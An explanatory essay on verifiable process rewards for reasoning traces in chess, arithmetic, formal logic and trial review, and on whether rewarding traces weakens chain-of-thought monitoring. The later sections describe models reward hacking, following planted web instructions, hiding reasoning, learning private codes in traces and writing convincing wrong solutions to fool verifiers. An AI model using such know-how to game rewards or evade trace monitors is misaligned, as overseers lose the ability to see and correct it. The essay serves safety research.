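Take a claim about the chance of winning. Stockfish gives its verdict in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts that number, c, into a percentage:

> Win rate = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

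If the engine puts the player 3.20 pawns ahead, c is 320 and the win rate is 76.5%. A claim within 0.1 percentage points of that earns full credit, one more than 10 points off earns nothing, and the score falls linearly in between. A model that claims 80% is 3.5 points off and scores 1 − 3.44/9.9, or 0.65. The table shows scores for a set of invented claims about the same move.

| Claim | Truth | Score |
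| --- | --- | --- |
| Captures a pawn on f4 | Correct | 1 |
| Does not give check | It gives check | 0 |
| Advantage of 2.50 pawns | 3.20 pawns | 0.79 |
| Win rate of 80% | 76.5% | 0.65 |
| Continuation of four moves | The first two match the engine's | 0.70 |
| Best move is the one with the highest claimed win rate | Correct | 1 |

With equal weights, these claims add 0.69 to the reward. A policy that picked the same move but got every claim wrong would add nothing, so the reward can separate two right answers by the truth of what precedes them. (The sample trace printed in the paper pairs an advantage of 3.20 pawns with a win rate of 87.03%. By the paper's own formula, at least one of those claims is wrong.)

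During training, the program keeps a running average of the score for each kind of claim and shifts weight towards the kinds with the lowest averages, with a minimum of 0.05 so that none drops out. All seven kinds started at about 0.14. The weight on claims about checks, which depend only on the rules, fell to the minimum within 20 steps, while the weight on predicted continuations rose to 0.24. Shifting the weights mattered most for models that had already been trained on more chess. After fine-tuning on a million positions instead of 10,000, the average win-rate error was 18.7 points with shifting weights and 22.0 with fixed ones.

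### Better moves, worse explanations

Kim and colleagues compared VPS with outcome-only GRPO, starting both from the same fine-tuned model.

| Model and training | Best move found | Choice matches own win rates | Average win-rate error | Captures described correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31.0 points | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45.2 points | 21.5% |
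| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 97.8% | 21.8 points | 61.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 34.6 points | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73.2 points | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 54.5% | 98.5% | 28.6 points | 52.3% |

Outcome-only training more than doubled move accuracy in both models but made their explanations worse on every measure in the table. VPS reached about the same move accuracy and improved the explanations, but they were still poor. With VPS, even Qwen3-8B misdescribed more than a third of captures, which can be read directly off the board.

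Kim and colleagues interpret the 31.2% to mean that nearly 70% of the Llama model's moves contradicted its own analysis, but in some of those cases the model probably left out win rates instead. Their scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and they observed that outcome-only models often omitted win rates or gave nearly the same one to every move. If the win rates that the Llama model still gave were as accurate as before training, about 59% of the expected ones must have been missing. A 4-billion-parameter model ended with an average error of 100 points and no matches, the same score it would get if it had stopped giving win rates. Omitting unrewarded analysis is a milder failure than giving analysis that contradicts the chosen move, though in both cases the text fails to explain the move.

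In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on outcomes alone without teaching it the layout. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, traces of 256 to 512 tokens led to the right move 86% of the time, and traces of more than 1,024 tokens 27% of the time. The long traces often went through legal moves without analysing them. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, traces shortened to about 200 tokens and the model was about as accurate, but with a limit of 512 it failed to learn the task. Kim and colleagues conclude that long traces reflect confusion. However, the comparison does not control for difficulty, and hard positions could cause both longer traces and more mistakes. The stronger evidence is that the 1,024-token limit removed most of the text with little loss of accuracy.

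### Arithmetic

The researchers repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. "Correct arithmetic" is the share of written calculations whose stated result is correct, and "consistency" is how often the final answer matches the conclusion of the trace.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct arithmetic | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
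| Fine-tuned only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Outcome-only, without the layout | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| Outcome-only, after fine-tuning | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, outcome-only training degraded both arithmetic and consistency, but in this table arithmetic improves slightly and only consistency falls. The abstract's claim does hold in the appendix, where training started from the pretrained version of the same model. There, outcome-only training lowered correct arithmetic from 66.9% to 61.8% and consistency from 85.1% to 73.1%.

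VPS scores well here largely because it was trained on these two measures. A further experiment that rewarded only one measure at a time is more informative. Rewarding consistency alone raised correct arithmetic to 86.3%, and rewarding arithmetic alone raised consistency to 81.7%, far above the 62.1% under outcome-only training. So training also improved some claims that the reward did not check.

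Correct arithmetic is also only a small part of what makes a step valid. For 15% of 80, plus 7, a trace could begin "80 × 0.5 = 40, 40 + 7 = 47". Both equations are true, but the first takes 50% of 80 instead of 15%. The program would accept both because it checks only whether each calculation is correct, not whether the problem calls for it.

### Judges at matched accuracy

To measure chess explanations separately from the training reward, Kim and colleagues had three language models rate traces from 1 to 5. They compared VPS with outcome-only models that had never learned the layout, at points in training where both found the best move equally often. With Qwen3-8B, VPS averaged 3.42 and the outcome-only model 2.58, and with the Llama model the averages were 3.27 and 2.27. All three judges preferred VPS. Only one judge was tested against a human annotator, and its ratings correlated with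 that person's at 0.69 to 0.89 on 50 traces.

This rules out better play as the reason for the better explanations, but it gives little evidence about whether the claims were true. The judges had instructions to ignore numerical accuracy when rating relevance and completeness. The definition of clarity favoured named moves, specific continuations and win rates, which are roughly what the VPS layout contains. Clarity and completeness improved most, by 0.9 to 1.5 points, while relevance to the position improved by 0.4 to 0.6. The comparison also included no fine-tuned model with outcome-only training, so the layout may account for much of the improvement that the paper attributes to the process reward.

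### Rules written for human reviewers

Some professions already set out their reasoning in a fixed layout. Medical reviewers who summarise clinical trials assess each trial's risk of bias by answering set questions, and a decision rule turns their answers into a rating. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to follow this procedure. To assess randomisation, for example, the model outputs whether the trial report describes a method, whether the method was truly random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. Under the decision rule, the risk is high if the method was not random and low if the trial passes on every question.

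The verifiable process reward gives credit for choosing the right question at each step, for answering it correctly, and for the right final rating. On the main test set, it raised accuracy from 81.5% under outcome-only training to 87.9%. Rewarding only the right sequence of questions gave 83.1%, so most of the gain came from checking the answers. Without a reward for the final rating, accuracy was only 40.2%, even with the full set of step checks.

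The final rating followed from the model's own answers in 89.5% of cases, but the paper gives no such figure for the outcome-only model, so it is unclear how much the step rewards contributed. The paper also reports that 75.0% of responses were both correct and coherent in this sense. This is inconsistent with the reported accuracy of 87.9%, because if 87.9% of responses were correct and 89.5% were coherent, at least 77.4% must have been both.

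The checking program is exact, but the labels it checks against come from a language model. Pronesti and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B each trial and its known rating and asked for step answers that justified the rating. Two master's students checked 20 of these traces and found 96.7% of the labels correct. A labeller that knows the conclusion may still favour answers that fit it, and any such bias would carry over into the reward. The reward also doesn't depend on the sentences between the labels, so a policy can be rewarded for a right answer even when the reason it gives is poor.

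A learned reward did worse in the same setting. When GPT-OSS scored the steps, accuracy was 78.2%, lower than with outcome-only training. The paper's text nevertheless describes the learned scorers as an improvement over outcome-only training.

### Steps that a prover accepts

Formal logic allows the strictest checks, because a theorem prover can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Chen, Zhou and Zhang found that a model rewarded only for outcomes solved 91% of hard logic problems but reasoned soundly in only 22% of responses. In their first attempt to check the steps, they asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write complete proofs in Lean. It earned the full reward on only 13.8% of the hard problems, and the proofs that passed were often a single catch-all command with little connection to the written reasoning.

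Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires less from the model, which writes each step in ordinary language and adds a short record with the step's number, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, its conclusion in formal notation and the rule applied. The prover fills in the proof of each step. A right answer earns 1.0 if every step passes and 0.3 if any fails, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The table shows an invented group of four responses.

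| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under outcome-only training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, every step passes | 1.0 | +1.68 | +0.58 |
| Right, one step fails | 0.3 | −0.37 | +0.58 |
| Right, most steps fail | 0.3 | −0.37 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.95 | −1.73 |

Once one response in a group passes every check, training discourages responses that reach the right answer but have steps that fail. Until then, it works like outcome-only training, so the policy can still learn even if it can't yet write a valid derivation.

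On the hard problems, accuracy was 93.0%, and a judge accepted both the answer and the reasoning in 76.1% of responses, so the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from 24% to 82%. On a harder set made after training, the share was 61%, against 14% for outcome-only training. This is the best evidence in the field that checking steps makes reasoning sounder, because the measure was a judge's verdict on the whole trace, not the prover's reward. The tidy layout may still make the judge more likely to accept a trace. Chen, Zhou and Zhang also note that the formal records may not cover everything in the written reasoning.

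*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards several parts of a response separately. Given some premises, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It writes one path for each possibility, and each path includes a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported". If the verdict in the "true" or "false" path is "supported", that path also contains a Lean proof. Each path can earn credit for the right verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts, and for agreement between the verdict, the proof and the final answer.

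Suppose the statement is true and the model answers "true", but Lean rejects its proof:

| Path | Verdict | Verdict reward | Proof reward | Agreement reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Supported | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Unsupported | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | Unsupported | 1 | None available | 1 |

The program compares each path with the corresponding path in other responses and applies the resulting advantage only to that path's tokens. The usual advantage for the answer and format still applies to the whole response. A failed proof can therefore lower the probability of its own path without lowering that of the other two.

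The results are less impressive than the design. They measure the accuracy of the final answer, averaged over six sets of logic problems:

| Setup for Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary language, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
| Translated, GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, GRPO with answer and format rewards | 92.7% |
| Translated, with path rewards added | 93.7% |
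| The same, with up to three proof repairs at test time | 96.5% |

Translation accounts for most of the gain, and the path rewards add one point. Training with random rewards came within a point of training with real ones. Swapping "true" and "false", so that the path rewards went to the wrong paths, cut accuracy to 72.8%, so the path rewards do affect the model. But the paper does not compare the soundness of the reasoning before and after training. The test set also favours the method, since it includes true and false statements only if Lean had already accepted a proof.

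Lean cannot certify the verdict "unknown", because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. It also cannot check whether the formal premises mean the same as the original sentences.

### Moves, citations and code

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, use puzzle solvers to check each move in Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. A move the solver prefers earns +1, another legal move usually earns 0, and an illegal one earns −1. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 29.0% under outcome-only training, although the two runs did not use the same amount of computation. The reward depends only on the move, so the text before it is as unconstrained as under outcome-only training. That is an advantage for someone who wants better play, but someone who wants sound explanations still faces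 the original problem, now with a short unrewarded trace before every move.

Looser checks can be applied to more kinds of work. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) check whether quoted passages appear in the sources, whether equations balance, whether test results belong to the version of the code they are attached to, and whether a crop of an image can be reproduced. On questions that require combining several documents, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.2%. Xu and colleagues stress that a passed check establishes only the property it tests; a quotation that appears in the source may still be irrelevant.

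The method of combining the answer and process rewards can also favor a wrong answer over a right one. After the first 50 updates, the program draws a random weight w for each question, then multiplies the answer reward by w and the process reward by 1 − w. A wrong answer that passes every check earns 1 − w and a right answer that passes none earns w, so the wrong answer earns more whenever w is below 0.5.

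### What a fixed layout costs

All these methods need a field with exact rules, a solver or at least a record to check against. Someone also has to decide in advance which claims a good trace should contain. The methods therefore suit chess, arithmetic, first-order logic and professional checklists much better than legal arguments or new mathematical ideas, unless the model can state the argument in a formal language. Models much larger than these are far better at that. Formal checks can also be extended to other kinds of reasoning by using their results to train a learned scorer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2026) reports that this improved scorers on ordinary-language reasoning too. However, a learned scorer can make mistakes, so the reward can again be wrong.

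Within their own fields, the layouts did not reduce accuracy, but they may make a model depend on its usual instructions. When Kim and colleagues changed the prompt to allow free-form reasoning, the VPS model's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.4%, and the outcome-only model's fell from 51.8% to 47.7%. By these figures, the VPS model's drop is slightly larger, although the paper describes it as smaller. A layout also limits what can be rewarded. A consideration that has no slot, such as a long-term weakness in a pawn structure, earns no reward, so training does not encourage the policy to mention it.

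### True claims and the claims that mattered

A model could select the best move immediately and then generate true statements about it. The statements would pass every check but would have played no part in selecting the move. Yu and colleagues similarly found traces that hardly affected the answer.

Kim and colleagues tested for this by editing finished traces. When they changed the order of the claimed win rates, the VPS model changed its final move in 93.6% of positions and the outcome-only model in 41.5%. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%. The VPS model clearly uses its win rates when it chooses a move. The models differ partly because one of the VPS model's rewards is for choosing the move with the highest win rate, and partly because the outcome-only model often left no useful win rates to edit.

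The test doesn't show how the model arrives at its win rates. It may work them out from the captures and continuations it has just described, or it may give the highest number to a move it was already likely to choose. Changing an earlier claim, such as the predicted continuation, and checking whether the win rate changes would help distinguish these two possibilities.

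## Are there good reasons to leave reasoning unrewarded?

Most of the remedies so far make the reward depend on the trace. Many safety researchers advise caution about this because they read traces to find out what a model is doing, and they fear they would learn less from a rewarded trace. This concern is different from DeepSeek's worries about exploration and reward hacking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of the case. It is a position paper whose 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Monitorability here means how well a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing.

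### The argument, step by step

The argument for leaving reasoning unrewarded starts from the fact that people read traces to learn how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls the trace "a boon for AI safety researchers", despite the limitation stated in its title. Developers also use monitors, programs that read traces and flag suspicious ones. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit a flaw in their reward, or obey instructions planted in a web page, often write in the trace that they are doing so. People have also used traces to find faulty tests and models that had recognised they were being tested.

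There are two reasons to expect traces to be informative. One is that hard tasks require them. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. The other reason is that models often think aloud even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit the less dependable of the two.

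The next premise is that outcome-only training does not reward the model for making its trace look good. Training shapes the trace only through the trace's effect on the answer, much as it shapes the model's internal activity. The trace can therefore contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer.

Rewarding a trace's appearance can favour a misleading trace over an accurate one. Suppose a policy knows the answer to "What is 15% of 80, plus 7?" by heart and writes two correct responses. In one, it states that it remembers the answer. In the other, it writes out a derivation that it didn't use. Outcome-only training rewards both equally. If a judge adds 0.2 for the first trace and 0.8 for the second, their advantages become −1 and +1. The derivation is more useful to a student learning percentages, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the model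 had memorised the answer. Researchers have also found that penalising unwanted content in traces risks hiding it.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats this as a measurement problem. It keeps its monitors out of training, as researchers keep a test set out of the training data, because a model can learn to do well on a test without behaving well elsewhere.

Korbak and colleagues do not rule out rewarding the reasoning process. They write that it might make traces less faithful, but could also make models reason more safely. They accept that a developer might reasonably choose it if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the traces only slightly less informative.

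### Policies and accidents

OpenAI has a policy against grading traces when training reasoning models. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* called on researchers across the industry to help preserve monitorability. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it did not train against monitors that read traces, with two exceptions. It had filtered some fine-tuning data using programs that could see the traces, and a technical error had let reward code see traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

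Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, much smaller accident of the same kind in training Opus 4.6, and unclear priorities about traces when Anthropic trained Opus 4. Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

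OpenAI found that it had also accidentally graded traces in several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses. It found no measurable effect of the traces on the grader's rewards, and its monitorability score stayed about the same during the affected training. In Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

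The remaining concern is that training could make rare but very important remarks disappear without changing an overall score. OpenAI's training runs may also be so large that even weak pressure on a small part of one adds up to more pressure than most published experiments have tested.

Mistakes like these seem avoidable. Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning trace in a response and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that setting up a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

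### Unrewarded traces can also become uninformative

Outcome-only training doesn't guarantee informative traces either. Yu and colleagues' puzzle-solving models wrote "reasoning process here" and then an answer, so their traces contained little worth protecting. The chess models that stopped giving win rates also lost useful information, even though their training didn't reward what the trace contained.

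Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They list large-scale outcome-based training among the threats to monitorability, because it doesn't reward a model for staying close to human language. Training can also put pressure on the trace indirectly. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give polished answers may polish its traces too. Human raters who see the traces may also prefer responses whose traces are reassuring, and a reward model trained on their ratings can pass this preference on to the model being trained.

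Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that this kind of spillover matters more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing rewards for traces, because leaving traces unrewarded may not be enough to keep them informative.

Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their traces. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its trace will find it hard to disguise it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and that better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning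 without writing it out. Control over the trace and the ability to reason without one are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI's Astra model may be an early case. Its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its traces contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report such changes. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some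 faster than expected.

There is also evidence that traces from large-scale reinforcement learning can remain readable. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If the original wording had carried a hidden code, the paraphrase should have broken it. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" also helped the model, but only to a limited extent. This suggests that the model needed the content of its traces for long chains of reasoning, at least in mathematics.

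### What each kind of reward encourages

The argument for leaving traces alone applies to some rewards much more than to others.

| Reward for | What earns it | What a model could fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | The required language, tone or style | A fluent account that has nothing to do with how it chose the answer |
| Step validity | Steps that a judge or program accepts | True steps that played no part in the choice |
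| Agreement | A trace that leads to the final answer | A justification for an answer it had already chosen |
| Causal use | An answer that changes when the trace is cut or altered | Dependence on the trace, by answering badly when interrupted or by relying on false or unreadable text |

Wording is the easiest thing to fake, because neither the problem nor the answer limits what the model can write. The risk depends on which kind of wording is rewarded. A reward for sounding careful encourages the model to leave out its guesses, but a reward for writing in English does little to encourage this, because the model can disclose a guess as easily in English as in a mixture of languages.

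Step validity is harder to fake when a program checks the claims, but rewarding it can discourage a policy from honestly recording its failed attempts. A policy that tries a bad approach and abandons it would score better by leaving the attempt out, even though a monitor might learn a lot from it. A reward for agreement can similarly discourage a policy from recording doubts and changes of mind.

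Causal use comes closest to what a monitor needs, because information that affects the answer has to pass through the trace. But the trace doesn't have to be readable for this, so a reward for causal use may work best alongside something that keeps the wording ordinary.

### The language-consistency reward

An early and well-known wording reward comes from DeepSeek. To stop the mixing of English and Chinese seen in R1-Zero, the team added a third term to R1's reward:

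> Language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If the target language is English, the trace "15% de 80 = zwölf, +7, neunzehn" scores 0, though its reasoning is valid, and the trace "reasoning process here" scores 1. On easy questions, GRPO can magnify small differences in this score, as it does with agreement scores. Suppose every response in a group is right and well formatted, but half the traces are entirely in English and the other half are 95% English. The entirely English traces then get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

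The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* tests the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same example traces as R1. The reward kept the language of the model's traces consistent during reinforcement learning, whereas without it they became steadily more mixed. Mathematics scores were comparable with the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer traces in one language and find them easier to read.

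The test measured the share of words in the right language, not how well readers understood the traces or whether the model used them. Still, this looks like a good tradeoff for a monitor, because the reward makes the trace easier to read and gives the model no obvious reason to change what it reports.

### Training a model to be checked

Attempts to reward legibility predate R1. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, on grade-school mathematics problems to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The prover earned reward in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool.

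Over several rounds of training, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role and worse at judging those it wrote in its deceptive role. The same training can therefore teach a model to be clear or to be convincing. The prover also gained only about half as much accuracy when trained for legibility as it did when rewarded for correctness alone.

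This work inspired Yu and colleagues' sufficiency measure, but they don't train their reader model against deceptive solutions, so a policy rewarded for sufficiency could learn the reader model's weaknesses. DeepSeekMath-V2 is closer to the original in this respect because its developers retrained the verifier as the proofs improved. Both the original work and DeepSeekMath-V2 rewarded text written for a reader, so it's unclear how well the method would work on private rough work.

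### Rewarding a trace for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should train for monitorability instead of only protecting it. Their reward depends on how much a trace reveals about the output that follows it. For each response, a program compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group:

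> Reward = [log P(output after its own trace) − log(average P(output after each trace))] / tokens in the output

Suppose a group has four traces and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If its probability is 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero, because its own trace adds no information about the output beyond what is in the question. The reward is also close to zero when the policy gives a short answer a probability near 1 after every trace, however good the answer's own trace is.

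A policy could raise this reward by learning a private code, for example by starting every trace that leads to option A with "Certainly". Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace, compared with the model before this training. If "Certainly" didn't lead to A before, the policy is penalized for making it do so. The penalty applies only to the output's tokens, and the information reward applies only to the trace's tokens. The penalty doesn't remove a code that the starting model already uses.

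The researchers tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after first making its traces worse with 200 steps of training on a reward for brevity. That training lowered a judge's rating of how complete and legible the traces were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered 24% of the loss. These gains are modest, at about 0.18 and 0.06 points on the four-point scale. The initial loss also shows that a length reward can make a trace less useful to a monitor even when it rewards only brevity.

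A judge can tell whether a trace contains the reasoning an answer needs, but not whether the model used it. Two other results are therefore more encouraging. In models whose traces nobody had deliberately made worse, the training helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks and made the answer depend on the reasoning more often. The researchers also found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its traces once they accounted for length.

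Even a real improvement in the trace can happen in two ways. The trace may reveal more about the strategy the model already had, or the model may switch to a strategy that is easier to describe. A switch may be welcome if the new strategy is safer, but the trace then describes a model that behaves differently from the original.

Anwar and colleagues leave the monitor's verdict out of the reward so that the model can't learn to evade a particular monitor. They also cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought limited and inconsistent gains. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports better results from a reward of this kind and from two methods in which a model learns from its own outputs. The gains varied between models and monitors, and the paper's two monitorability scores sometimes led to different conclusions on the same task.

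### Middle courses

A developer who doesn't want to reward traces can still give the model good examples to learn from first. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of traces in a natural, conversational style before reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues found that even two expert traces made a difference on their puzzles. But the effect can fade. The 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's language test had learned from the same examples as R1, and its traces still drifted into mixed languages without the extra reward.

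Fine-tuning also puts some pressure on traces, because someone chooses the examples. Redwood Research warns that if those examples come from an earlier model with uninformative traces, the new model's traces may be uninformative too.

Developers could also measure monitorability without rewarding it. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if it falls during training, a developer could return to an earlier version of the model. Choosing between a few saved versions gives the model far less opportunity to learn what scores well than rewarding monitorability across millions of responses would.

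Developers can also reward a separate explanation that the model writes after its trace. R1's training did this for general requests, basing the helpfulness reward only on the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning. But the harmlessness reward was based on the whole response, including the trace. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, this is riskier because it can reward the model for making its reasoning look harmless.

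Rewarding only the explanation lets a developer ask for clear, rigorous text without grading the reasoning trace, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with proofs. The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce both. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their thinking and their output, so that rewards for the output also affect the thinking. The explanation can also read well but leave out how the model found its answer. A reader can check for this by comparing the explanation with the trace, if the trace is still informative.
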